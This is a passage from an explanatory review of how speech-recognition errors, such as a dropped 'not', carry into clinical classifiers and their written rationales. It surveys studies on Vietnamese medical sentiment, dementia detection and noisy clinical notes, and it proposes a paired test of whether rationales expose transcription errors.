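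| "That swelling has gone down and that fever has not gone" | 3 substitutions | 27% | intact |

The transcript with three times the error rate is the safer one to give to a classifier.

Some newer measures grade errors by their consequences. In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score errors from 0 (harmless) to 1, using severity judgements made with the help of large language models. One of their test texts forbids sending a draft to a client until the speaker approves it. Adding a repeated "I" and an "uh" scored 0.06, while changing three words so that the draft could go out before approval scored 0.76. WER would count two errors in the first case and three in the second.

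### When "not" goes missing

Suppose the recogniser drops "not" from the fever sentence. The classifier receives good news about both symptoms, answers POSITIVE and writes "The fever has gone." That rationale is grounded in the transcript but false about the patient. It may also be faithful, if the words "the fever has gone" made the model answer POSITIVE. The language model has made no mistake, and a test of its faithfulness would not detect the transcription error.

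A model might also guess the missing word, because "but" normally introduces a contrast and the faulty transcript contains none. If the model concluded that "not" had been lost and wrote "The patient still has a fever", its rationale would be true of the patient but unsupported by the transcript. A groundedness check would then reject this rationale, even though it is better than one that repeats the transcription error.

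Telling models to infer what a speaker meant doesn't reliably help them handle transcription errors. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, turned 1,500 written questions into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result. Four language models answered each question using the transcript and an error-free passage of text. The researchers then warned the models that the question might contain transcription errors and asked them to infer what the speaker meant. This changed the models' average F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by between −3.7 and +0.6 points.

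A stronger language model didn't make up for a bad transcript either. At the worst noise level, the recogniser got about half of the characters wrong, and each model kept between 63 and 71 per cent of the F1 it reached on the original questions. Jung and Choi conclude that the loss happens mainly in the recogniser. A single wrong character could change what a question asked about, as when "the Qing dynasty" became "the first dynasty".

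*VākQA* (2026), a Telugu study, used a speech recogniser with a word error rate of 30.25 per cent. In one question, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar, and the model's answer changed from "fungus" to "heat". Compared with correct transcripts, automatic ones made 11.9 per cent of the answers worse and 4.8 per cent better. The net loss was therefore 7.1 percentage points, although 16.7 per cent of the answers became better or worse.

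Results for classification vary more. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (2024) found that a WER of about 12 per cent hardly affected emotion recognition in one collection of recordings. In another, some automatic transcripts gave better results than human ones, possibly because some of the recogniser's wrong words happened to fit the correct emotion. *Revise, Reason, and Recognize* (2024) reports a loss of more than 4 per cent even with the best recogniser tested, and no consistent relationship between WER and accuracy. Such a relationship would be surprising, because WER counts errors in every word and a label may depend on only one or two.

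### Medical conversations in Vietnamese

*Sentiment Reasoning for Healthcare*, by Nguyen and colleagues, covers every step from speech to rationale. The first version dates from July 2024, and the paper appeared in 2025 in the industry track of ACL, a leading language-processing conference. The recordings come from *VietMed* (Le-Duc, 2024), a collection that includes 16 hours of transcribed medical speech. The speech recogniser also builds on that work and had a word error rate (WER) of 29.6 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues call this acceptable for real medical conversations and cite a range of 17 to 31 per cent for difficult recordings, so their error rate is near the top of that range.

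They cut the conversations into short pieces, 5,695 for training and 2,183 for testing. Many pieces break off mid-sentence, and the annotators had to judge each one without its context. The labels cover facts as well as feelings. NEGATIVE is for diseases, symptoms, risks and distress, and POSITIVE is for recovery, good outcomes and pleasant emotions. NEUTRAL is for advice, questions, descriptions of processes, very short pieces, and pieces in which good and bad balance out.

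GPT-3.5 proposed a label and a brief rationale for each piece, and three annotators corrected them independently. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa below 0.5. Ambiguity may be one reason. For example, the fever sentence contains both good and bad news, and the guidelines could support either NEGATIVE or NEUTRAL. The annotators then met with a linguist and a reviewer with a biomedical background, and all five had to agree on each label and rationale. As a result, even ambiguous pieces have a single answer. Seeing GPT-3.5's suggestions first may also have biased the annotators towards its choices.

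The resulting rationales are only a few words long. A remark that patients may suffer emotional disturbances and sometimes depression is labelled NEGATIVE, with the rationale "Emotional disorder". A sentence about hormones in the blood is labelled NEUTRAL, with the rationale "Objective description of hormones". Many NEUTRAL rationales contain little more than "Objective description", which nearly restates the label.

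Four of the models could write rationales. ViT5 (223 million parameters) and BARTpho (139 million) learned labels and rationales as two tasks. Vistral-7B and vmlu-llm, both based on Mistral 7B, learned to write the label before the rationale. In both cases, the rationale can't have influenced the label. PhoBERT and ViHealthBERT, conventional classifiers with 110 million parameters, can't write rationales, so they served as baselines.

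### Labels from human and automatic transcripts

The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, human transcript | Accuracy, ASR transcript | Macro-F1, human transcript | Macro-F1, ASR transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT | label only | 66.74 | 61.66 | 66.51 | 61.02 |
| ViHealthBERT | label only | 67.52 | 61.98 | 67.41 | 61.67 |
| ViT5 | label only | 66.28 | 61.57 | 65.45 | 60.64 |
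| ViT5 | with rationales | 66.33 | 61.89 | 66.15 | 61.43 |
| BARTpho | label only | 65.23 | 60.56 | 64.27 | 59.44 |
| BARTpho | with rationales | 66.19 | 61.29 | 65.85 | 60.72 |
| vmlu-llm | label only | 65.92 | 62.16 | 64.83 | 60.11 |
| vmlu-llm | with rationales | 67.29 | 63.95 | 66.87 | 62.89 |
| Vistral-7B | label only | 67.16 | 62.99 | 66.76 | 61.74 |
| Vistral-7B | with rationales | 68.12 | 63.54 | 67.81 | 62.85 |

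Macro-F1 was 4.0 to 5.7 points lower on ASR transcripts for every model. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect as marginal. It is small for transcripts with nearly one error for every three words, but large compared with the other differences in the table. For the four models that can write rationales, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 points on ASR transcripts, or about 94 fewer correct labels on the 2,183 test items. Training on rationales offset about 18 of those losses.

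Training on rationales also gave no clear protection against transcription errors. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average with or without it.

The net loss of 94 items doesn't show how many labels changed. As in the Telugu study, some transcription errors may have turned wrong answers into right ones. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction, or which labels replaced which on ASR transcripts. On human transcripts, Vistral-7B mostly confused NEUTRAL with the other two labels and rarely confused NEGATIVE with POSITIVE. Losing a "not" in transcription could cause this second, more serious confusion.

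### How large is the gain from rationales?

The abstract of the published version reports a 2 per cent increase in both accuracy and macro-F1, as does the 2024 workshop version. In the results, rationales raised accuracy by an average of 0.84 points on human transcripts and 0.85 on ASR transcripts, and no model gained as much as 2 points on either. Macro-F1 rose by an average of 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively, or 2.1 and 2.5 per cent of the label-only score. The figure in the abstract therefore fits the relative gain in macro-F1 but not the gain in accuracy.

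Is a gain of 0.84 points more than chance? The standard error of an accuracy A measured on n items is

√(A(1 − A) / n)

The standard error for an accuracy of 0.67 on 2,183 items is 1.0 point, so the average gain is smaller than the sampling error of one accuracy figure. This comparison is too pessimistic, because both versions of each model labelled the same items, and an item that is hard for both adds nothing to the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends paired comparisons wherever practical.

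A paired comparison looks only at the items that one version labelled correctly and the other didn't. If the rationale-trained version alone was right on b items and the label-only version alone on c, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Vistral-7B got 1,487 items right with rationales and 1,466 without, a gain of 21 items, or 0.96 points. If it got 41 items right only with rationales and 20 right only without them, the standard error is 0.36 points, well below the gain. If those counts are 111 and 90, the standard error is 0.65 points, and the gain could easily be chance. The published totals are the same in both cases, so only the item-by-item results could distinguish them. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these standard errors, because pieces cut from the same conversation resemble one another.

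Nguyen and colleagues used a different paired test, which compared the four models' accuracies with and without rationales. They called the gains significant at the 0.1 level, which is less strict than the usual 0.05. Their test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the human-transcript accuracies in the table. It shows that the gain was fairly consistent across the four models, two of which share the same base model. It doesn't measure how much a model's accuracy would vary between training runs, and they report only one result per model.

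The paper also prints code for this test, but the numbers in the code don't match the results. For example, ViT5's accuracy with rationales is 64.27 per cent in the code and 66.33 per cent in the results. With the code's numbers, rationales lower accuracy by 0.1 points on average and the p-value is about 0.9, so the code doesn't reproduce the reported finding. The numbers in the code may be left over from an earlier round of experiments.

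There is still some evidence for a real gain, since rationales raised accuracy and macro-F1 for all four models on both kinds of transcript. The evidence is less convincing because the gain did not hold up when the researchers had GPT-3.5 expand the human rationales into one or two sentences, or into a step-by-step account of the medical condition and its progress. The table shows accuracy on human transcripts in per cent.

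| Model | Label only | Short human rationales | Expanded rationales | Step-by-step rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT5 | 66.28 | 66.33 | 66.61 | 66.19 |
| BARTpho | 65.23 | 66.19 | 65.64 | 64.64 |
| vmlu-llm | 65.92 | 67.29 | 68.67 | 68.21 |
| Vistral-7B | 67.16 | 68.12 | 66.88 | 67.06 |

Three of the four models did slightly worse with step-by-step rationales than with labels alone. Only vmlu-llm improved with every format. On an English translation of the data, rationales raised accuracy by about 1.7 points for Flan-T5 and 1.6 for Mistral 7B but lowered it by 0.4 for mT0.

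The practical benefit is also modest. ViHealthBERT, trained only on labels, was more accurate on human transcripts than three of the four rationale-trained models, including one with more than 60 times as many parameters. On ASR transcripts, the two large rationale-trained models did better than ViHealthBERT by 1.6 and 2.0 points.

### Did the rationales get worse?

Nguyen and colleagues compared the generated rationales with the human ones and concluded that the generated rationales were of about the same quality on both kinds of transcript. They based this on BERTScore, which stayed near 0.8. ROUGE-L scores, which measure shared wording, were less consistent.

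| Model | ROUGE-L, human transcript | ROUGE-L, ASR transcript | BERTScore, human transcript | BERTScore, ASR transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT5 | 0.365 | 0.335 | 0.809 | 0.804 |
| BARTpho | 0.366 | 0.373 | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| vmlu-llm | 0.379 | 0.366 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Vistral-7B | 0.388 | 0.334 | 0.810 | 0.799 |

ROUGE-L fell for three of the four models. It fell most for Vistral-7B, the most accurate model on human transcripts, which lost 14 per cent of its original score. Vistral-7B's BERTScore also fell the most, though only by 0.011.

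A change of 0.011 is hard to interpret because the paper gives no BERTScore for bad rationales. Pairing each generated rationale with the human rationale for a different item would provide one. If these mismatched pairs also scored 0.75 or more, a steady 0.8 would be little evidence of good rationales. BERTScore can also stay high when a missing "not" reverses a rationale's meaning.

A steady similarity score despite transcription errors isn't clearly a good sign. If the transcript wrongly records that the fever has gone, a rationale based on it should differ from the human rationale, which describes what the patient really said. Similarity could remain high because the recogniser rarely got the important words wrong, or because the model writes stock phrases such as "Objective description" whatever the transcript contains.

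The opposite problem appears among the errors that Vistral-7B made with more than 99 per cent confidence. One speaker thanked someone for "extremely useful and practical" advice, then talked about hospital patients. The annotators labelled this NEUTRAL and gave the rationale "Objective description". The model labelled it POSITIVE and gave "useful and practical information". The model's rationale shares no content with the human one, so it would score badly, but it may well name the words that led the model to the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that such keywords caused the errors. They could have checked by deleting "useful and practical" and running the model again.

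Nguyen and colleagues report no such test, so the claim in their abstract that the rationales improve transparency remains untested. ROUGE and BERTScore measure similarity to human rationales, not faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who presents a model's written reasoning as a way to interpret the model should also report an assessment of faithfulness.

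The data would suit such a test well because each recording has a human transcript and an ASR transcript, which differ only where the recogniser made mistakes. The ASR transcript could therefore serve as the counterfactual input. Where a model's label changes between the two, researchers could check whether its new rationale mentions any of the words that differ. These edits would also be more realistic than random adjectives, because they are real transcription errors. Many pairs would differ in several places, so researchers would have to correct one error at a time to find the one that changed the label.

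### Leaving out the transcript

Some models accept the recording directly, which avoids transcription errors and preserves tone of voice. In Jung and Choi's noisy conditions, an audio model scored on average 5.8 F1 points higher than a speech recogniser combined with a similar language model. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite, as their best audio model, Qwen2-Audio, reached 58.84 per cent accuracy with rationales and 58.15 without, compared with 63.95 per cent for the best model using ASR transcripts. The two studies differ in language, task and models, so neither shows which approach is better in general.

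An audio model's rationale can still misdescribe the recording. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that reasoned about sounds before answering questions. Shortening the reasoning or adding mistakes to it tended to change the answers, which suggests that the answers depended on it. But when the researchers replaced the sound with silence, one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, often went on describing things it could not have heard. On one benchmark, a judge model rated this reasoning 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to the reasoning about the original sound. The other model, Qwen2.5-Omni, more often reported that it could hear nothing. A clinician who doubts an audio model's rationale has no transcript to compare it with and would have to listen to the recording.

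## Which transcription errors change clinical meaning, and does the rationale reveal them?

Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, but clinicians need to know whether an error changes the clinical meaning. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) compared word error rate with doctors' judgments of 298 faulty transcripts of patients' remarks. Of these, 123 came from automated follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 175 from mock consultations with family doctors. Two eye doctors read each transcript beside the correct version and judged whether the faulty version alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition.

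| Rating | Effect on the clinician's understanding | Patient's words | Automatic transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "been feeling fine actually" | "it's sitting fine actually" |
| 1 | A change with minimal clinical impact | "i don't vape or anything" | "vape anything" |
| 2 | A change with significant clinical impact | "it's not painful, just a bit gritty" | "it's painful" |

The examples for ratings 1 and 2 come from the doctors' instructions. The doctors gave the same rating 79 per cent of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54) and settled the rest by discussion. Most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one.

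In one mock consultation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat" but could feel something in the lips. The software transcribed "Not throat" as "not so", which no longer rules out a life-threatening reaction. That transcript had a rating of 2 and a word error rate of 12 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the harmless "sitting fine" transcript.

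Ellis and colleagues scored both transcripts with 28 existing measures, and the dangerous one scored better on all of them. Its BERTScore, for example, was 0.97 (“not so”), compared with 0.89 for the other transcript (“sitting fine”). Nguyen and colleagues relied on BERTScore when they concluded that transcription errors had not made their rationales worse.

Across 278 transcripts, word error rate correlated only weakly with the doctors' ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.21, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The best measure, which uses a small language model to estimate whether each version of a remark implies the other, reached 0.42 in magnitude. However, the study excluded transcripts with no errors, which have no clinical impact, and including them would raise the correlation. The study therefore shows that word error rate is poor at ranking faulty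 transcripts by clinical impact, but not that it is unrelated to safety.

The researchers also built an automatic judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a program that rewrote its instructions after mistakes on training examples. On 50 test remarks, the judge gave the doctors' agreed rating 90 per cent of the time. The two doctors' original ratings matched the agreed ones 94 and 80 per cent of the time, but they had the advantage of having settled the agreed ratings themselves. Because the judge needs the correct transcript as well as the faulty one, a hospital could use it to choose a speech recogniser, but not to warn a clinician about errors in a new conversation that nobody has transcribed by hand.

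### The same consultation with added noise

*Beyond WER*, a June 2026 study, traced transcription errors into clinical notes. It added either background voices or steadier noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic to recordings of 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours in all. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and a language model, Qwen3-235B, turned each transcript into a structured note with a level of urgency. The model, instructions and settings stayed the same, so any difference between two notes came from the transcripts.

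| Type of error | Clean recording | Noisy recording | Effect on the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra speech | An ache in the right ankle | The same ache, a question about blood in the stool, and "I take Metformin" | Adds unsupported symptoms or medicines |
| Wrong number or unit | Breathless after 3 or 4 flights of stairs | Breathless after three or four steps | Makes a mild limitation severe |
| Lost negation | The patient doesn't see a larger circular rash | The patient sees the rash | Records a symptom the patient denied |
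| Wrong time | Intense pain for two hours | Intense pain for two days | Makes the problem seem less urgent |

GPT-5.2 extracted a list of facts from the human transcripts, and doctors corrected it. The model then scored each note from 1 to 5 against the corrected list, and the researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as unsafe. The steadier noise added 0.71 percentage points to the word error rate but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes.

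The small rise in word error rate may understate how much the transcripts changed, because noise can remove some errors while causing others, and the rate reflects only the net change. The language model may also write a different note after even a harmless change of wording. Rewording the clean transcripts without changing their meaning would show how much of the increase comes from this sensitivity to wording.

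With the steadier noise, the urgency level usually stayed the same as for the clean recording, even as unsafe notes became more common. A classifier could likewise keep its label while adding a false symptom to its rationale. Checking only whether noise changes the label would miss this error.

The researchers also tested a safeguard under the loudest noise. The model had to support each safety-relevant entry with a quotation from the transcript, and a simple program discarded any quotation that did not match the transcript exactly. High-risk entries without a remaining quotation were left blank. The safeguard reduced the number of unsafe notes with both kinds of noise.

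However, the program checked quotations against the noisy transcript, not the recording. "I take Metformin" would pass, and so would a quotation reporting the rash that the patient had denied. The check can remove statements that the language model invented but not those that the recogniser introduced, and a groundedness check on a rationale has the same limit.

### When recognition errors look like symptoms

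Dementia detection is particularly hard because the way a person speaks is part of the evidence. The words in De and Pavuluri's pain experiment were fixed in advance and carried no information about the speaker, but in a common dementia test, people describe a drawing of a kitchen in their own words. Their pauses, repetitions and missing details can all be signs of the disease, and a transcription error can create or remove such signs.

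Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, introduced errors into human transcripts of such descriptions to find out which kinds matter most. Deleting 40 per cent of the words reduced the classifier's F1 by more than 10 per cent. Substitutions at the same rate reduced it by 6.3 per cent, and insertions by 2.8 per cent.

Deletions probably did the most harm because they break up sentences, and measures of sentence structure and the flow of ideas were among the most important of the 507 speech and language measures the classifier used. The substituted and inserted words were common or likely ones, so they left more of the structure intact. Deletions also did the most harm in a second group, which included people with milder impairment. But the researchers placed the errors at random, whereas a real recogniser probably fails more often on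 words that a person mumbles or says quickly.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a real speech recogniser with a word error rate of 33.9 per cent. They took a classifier trained on human transcripts and tested it on 48 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease.

| Transcript | Patients detected | Healthy people labelled as patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
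| Human | 20 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 88% |
| Automatic | 23 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 88% |

Eight labels changed, but accuracy was equal because four were corrected and four became wrong. In three of the four new errors, the classifier labelled healthy people as patients.

Kang and colleagues attribute the steady accuracy to the kinds of words the recogniser got wrong. In transcripts whose labels stayed the same, about 60 per cent of the errors were in very common words that carry little information about the picture, and the error rate for words describing the picture, such as "cookie" and "sink", was only 14.3 per cent. Healthy people used about twice as many of these descriptive words as patients did, and removing such words from the human transcripts moved the classifier's output towards Alzheimer's disease. That could explain the extra false alarms, because a healthy person's description looks more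 like a patient's when the recogniser loses some of the content. But there were only three extra false alarms, so they could also be due to chance.

Some automatic transcripts led to more accurate classification than human ones. *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used 18 speech recognisers, each before and after extra training on similar recordings, to make 36 sets of transcripts. The test speakers were the same 48 that Kang and colleagues used. With BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier, average accuracy was 81.7 per cent on human transcripts. Seven of the automatic sets did better, and the best reached 84.6 per cent with a word error rate of 28.7 per cent. The recogniser with the lowest error rate, 26.4 per cent, led to an accuracy of only 79.2 per cent.

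Liu and colleagues suggest that recognisers make different errors on patients' speech than on healthy people's. The automatic transcripts of patients had fewer words, shorter sentences and higher rates of fillers and repetitions than the human transcripts. The errors may therefore have exaggerated real differences between the groups. However, a gain of 2.9 points represents fewer than two of the 48 people, and the best of 36 attempts would probably look good by chance. The results show that a higher error rate does not always lower accuracy, but they are weak evidence that errors improve it.

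A classifier that benefits from such errors could write a misleading rationale. Suppose a patient says, "The boy is standing on a stool and reaching for the cookie jar", and the recogniser produces "boy standing stool cookie jar". The classifier predicts dementia and writes, "The speaker uses short, incomplete sentences." Like "The fever has gone", this rationale would be grounded in the transcript and might be faithful, but it would be false about the patient.

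The recogniser may have dropped the words because the patient mumbled, which could be a real sign of illness, or because the microphone was too far away. A clinician cannot tell which from the rationale. If the hospital installed a better recogniser, the patient's label might change even though their speech had not. None of the classifiers in these three studies wrote rationales, so this danger is an inference from their results.

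### Does a rationale warn its reader?

A rationale can help a reader notice a transcription error if it quotes the words behind the label. For example, a clinician who sees "not so" quoted as the patient's answer about their throat may find the phrase odd and play the recording. A rationale such as "The patient's symptoms appear mild" gives the clinician no quoted words to check.

Even when models receive the recording, their rationales often omit what influenced them. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge the quality of recorded speech. They changed one property of a clip at a time, asked five of the models to choose between clips and explain the choice, and then searched the rationales for words that named the change.

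In the table, a preference of 0.5 means the models chose the changed and original clips equally often, with ties counted as half. The silence row and the mentions in the loudness row cover only one model, UniSRM.

| Change to the clip | Preference for the changed clip | Rationales that named the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.58 | at most about 1% |
| One second of silence at each end | 0.07 | at most about 1% |
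| Fuller wording with the same meaning | 0.71 | at most 3% |
| The same speech repeated | 0.46 | 6–28%, depending on the model |

The loudness result is weak evidence that rationales leave out what decided a comparison. The average preference was close to 0.5, so loudness may have decided few of the comparisons, and the rationales for the rest had no reason to mention it. The silence result is much stronger evidence, because UniSRM nearly always rejected the clip with added silence, yet almost none of its rationales mentioned silence. They all used general terms such as "naturalness", "prosody" (the rhythm and melody of speech) or "quality".

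A word search can miss indirect descriptions, and Huo and colleagues do not claim to know what happened inside the models. Judging a recording's quality is a different task from judging a patient's health, so the percentages may not apply to the latter. But a dementia classifier could easily use phrases such as "reduced fluency" in the same way. Such phrases fit many transcripts and do not identify the words a clinician should check.

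A rationale can also name the right cue but misinterpret it. One model compared two recordings of the same person reading a sentence, once in a neutral voice and once in a sad one. It scored the neutral version 9 out of 10 and the sad version 2. Its rationale cited the sad voice's flat intonation, slow pace and pauses as signs of an artificial voice. Similarly, a rationale about dementia could describe a patient's pauses correctly but give the wrong cause.

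### Correcting the transcript before reasoning

Another approach is to correct the transcript before the classifier uses it. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In one, a language model receives several of the speech recogniser's most probable transcripts, with instructions about emotion, and produces a corrected version. In the other, a model corrects the single most probable transcript using units of sound taken from the recording. Li reports that both methods improved emotion recognition.

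These methods use more information than the models in Jung and Choi's experiment, which received only the faulty text and a warning about errors. If the recogniser's top choice has lost the word "not", its second choice or the audio may still contain it.

Correcting a transcript is riskier when speech errors are themselves evidence. A language model that makes a transcript more fluent may delete repetitions or replace confused words that were really the patient's. The classifier would then lose signs of dementia, and its rationale might describe the patient's sentences as clear. Instructions about emotion carry a similar risk, because the model may replace an unclear word with one that fits the expected emotion. The classifier could then cite that word as evidence for the same emotion. Keeping the original transcript and marking every corrected word would at least let a clinician see which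 evidence came from the correction.

### A paired test of labels and rationales

The following test is a proposal, not an account of a published experiment. It would check directly whether rationales expose transcription errors:

1. A person and a speech recogniser transcribe the same recordings.
2. The same model labels both transcripts and writes a rationale for each label.
3. Annotators mark every passage where the transcripts differ.
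4. For each recording with an error, they record whether the label changed and whether the rationale for the automatic transcript relies on a misrecognised passage.

There are four possible outcomes. In the examples, the patient says, "The swelling has gone down but the fever has not gone", and the model labels the human transcript NEGATIVE.

| Label | Does the rationale rely on the error? | Example from the automatic transcript | What it would show |
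|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Yes | "not" is missing: POSITIVE, "The fever has gone." | A clinician who checks the stated reason can find the error |
| Changed | No | "not" is missing: POSITIVE, "The swelling has gone down." | The rationale leaves out what changed the label and gives no warning |
| Same | Yes | "down" is missing: NEGATIVE, "The swelling has gone but the fever remains." | A correct label can come with a false statement about the patient |
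| Same | No | "down" is missing: NEGATIVE, "The patient still has a fever." | The error affected neither the label nor the rationale |

A deleted word cannot appear in a rationale, so a word search would not be enough. Annotators would have to judge whether the rationale repeats the altered meaning, as "The fever has gone" does. They should also mark vague rationales such as "The news is bad" separately, since these contain too little detail to repeat the error.

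As in the correlational counterfactual test, faithful rationales should rely on errors more often when the label changes than when it stays the same. Suppose 60 labels change and 240 do not. If the rationales rely on an error in 36 of the 60 cases (60 per cent) and 48 of the 240 (20 per cent), they fit this pattern. If the rate is 60 per cent in both groups, the rationales may simply be repeating much of the transcript.

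Researchers would need to correct errors one at a time and also label each human transcript several times, to measure how often labels change without any transcription error. Clinicians could also rate each error on Ellis and colleagues' scale, to distinguish minor errors, such as a missing "um", from those that can change clinical meaning, such as a missing "not".

The test would need a fairly large set of recordings. In Kang and colleagues' study, 8 of 48 labels changed, and at that rate 100 changed labels would require about 600 recordings. Nguyen and colleagues' Vietnamese test set is probably large enough, because their models lost a net average of 94 correct labels, so at least that many labels changed on average. For English, Ellis and colleagues have released their 175 remarks from mock consultations, along with the doctors' ratings, which would be enough for a small trial.
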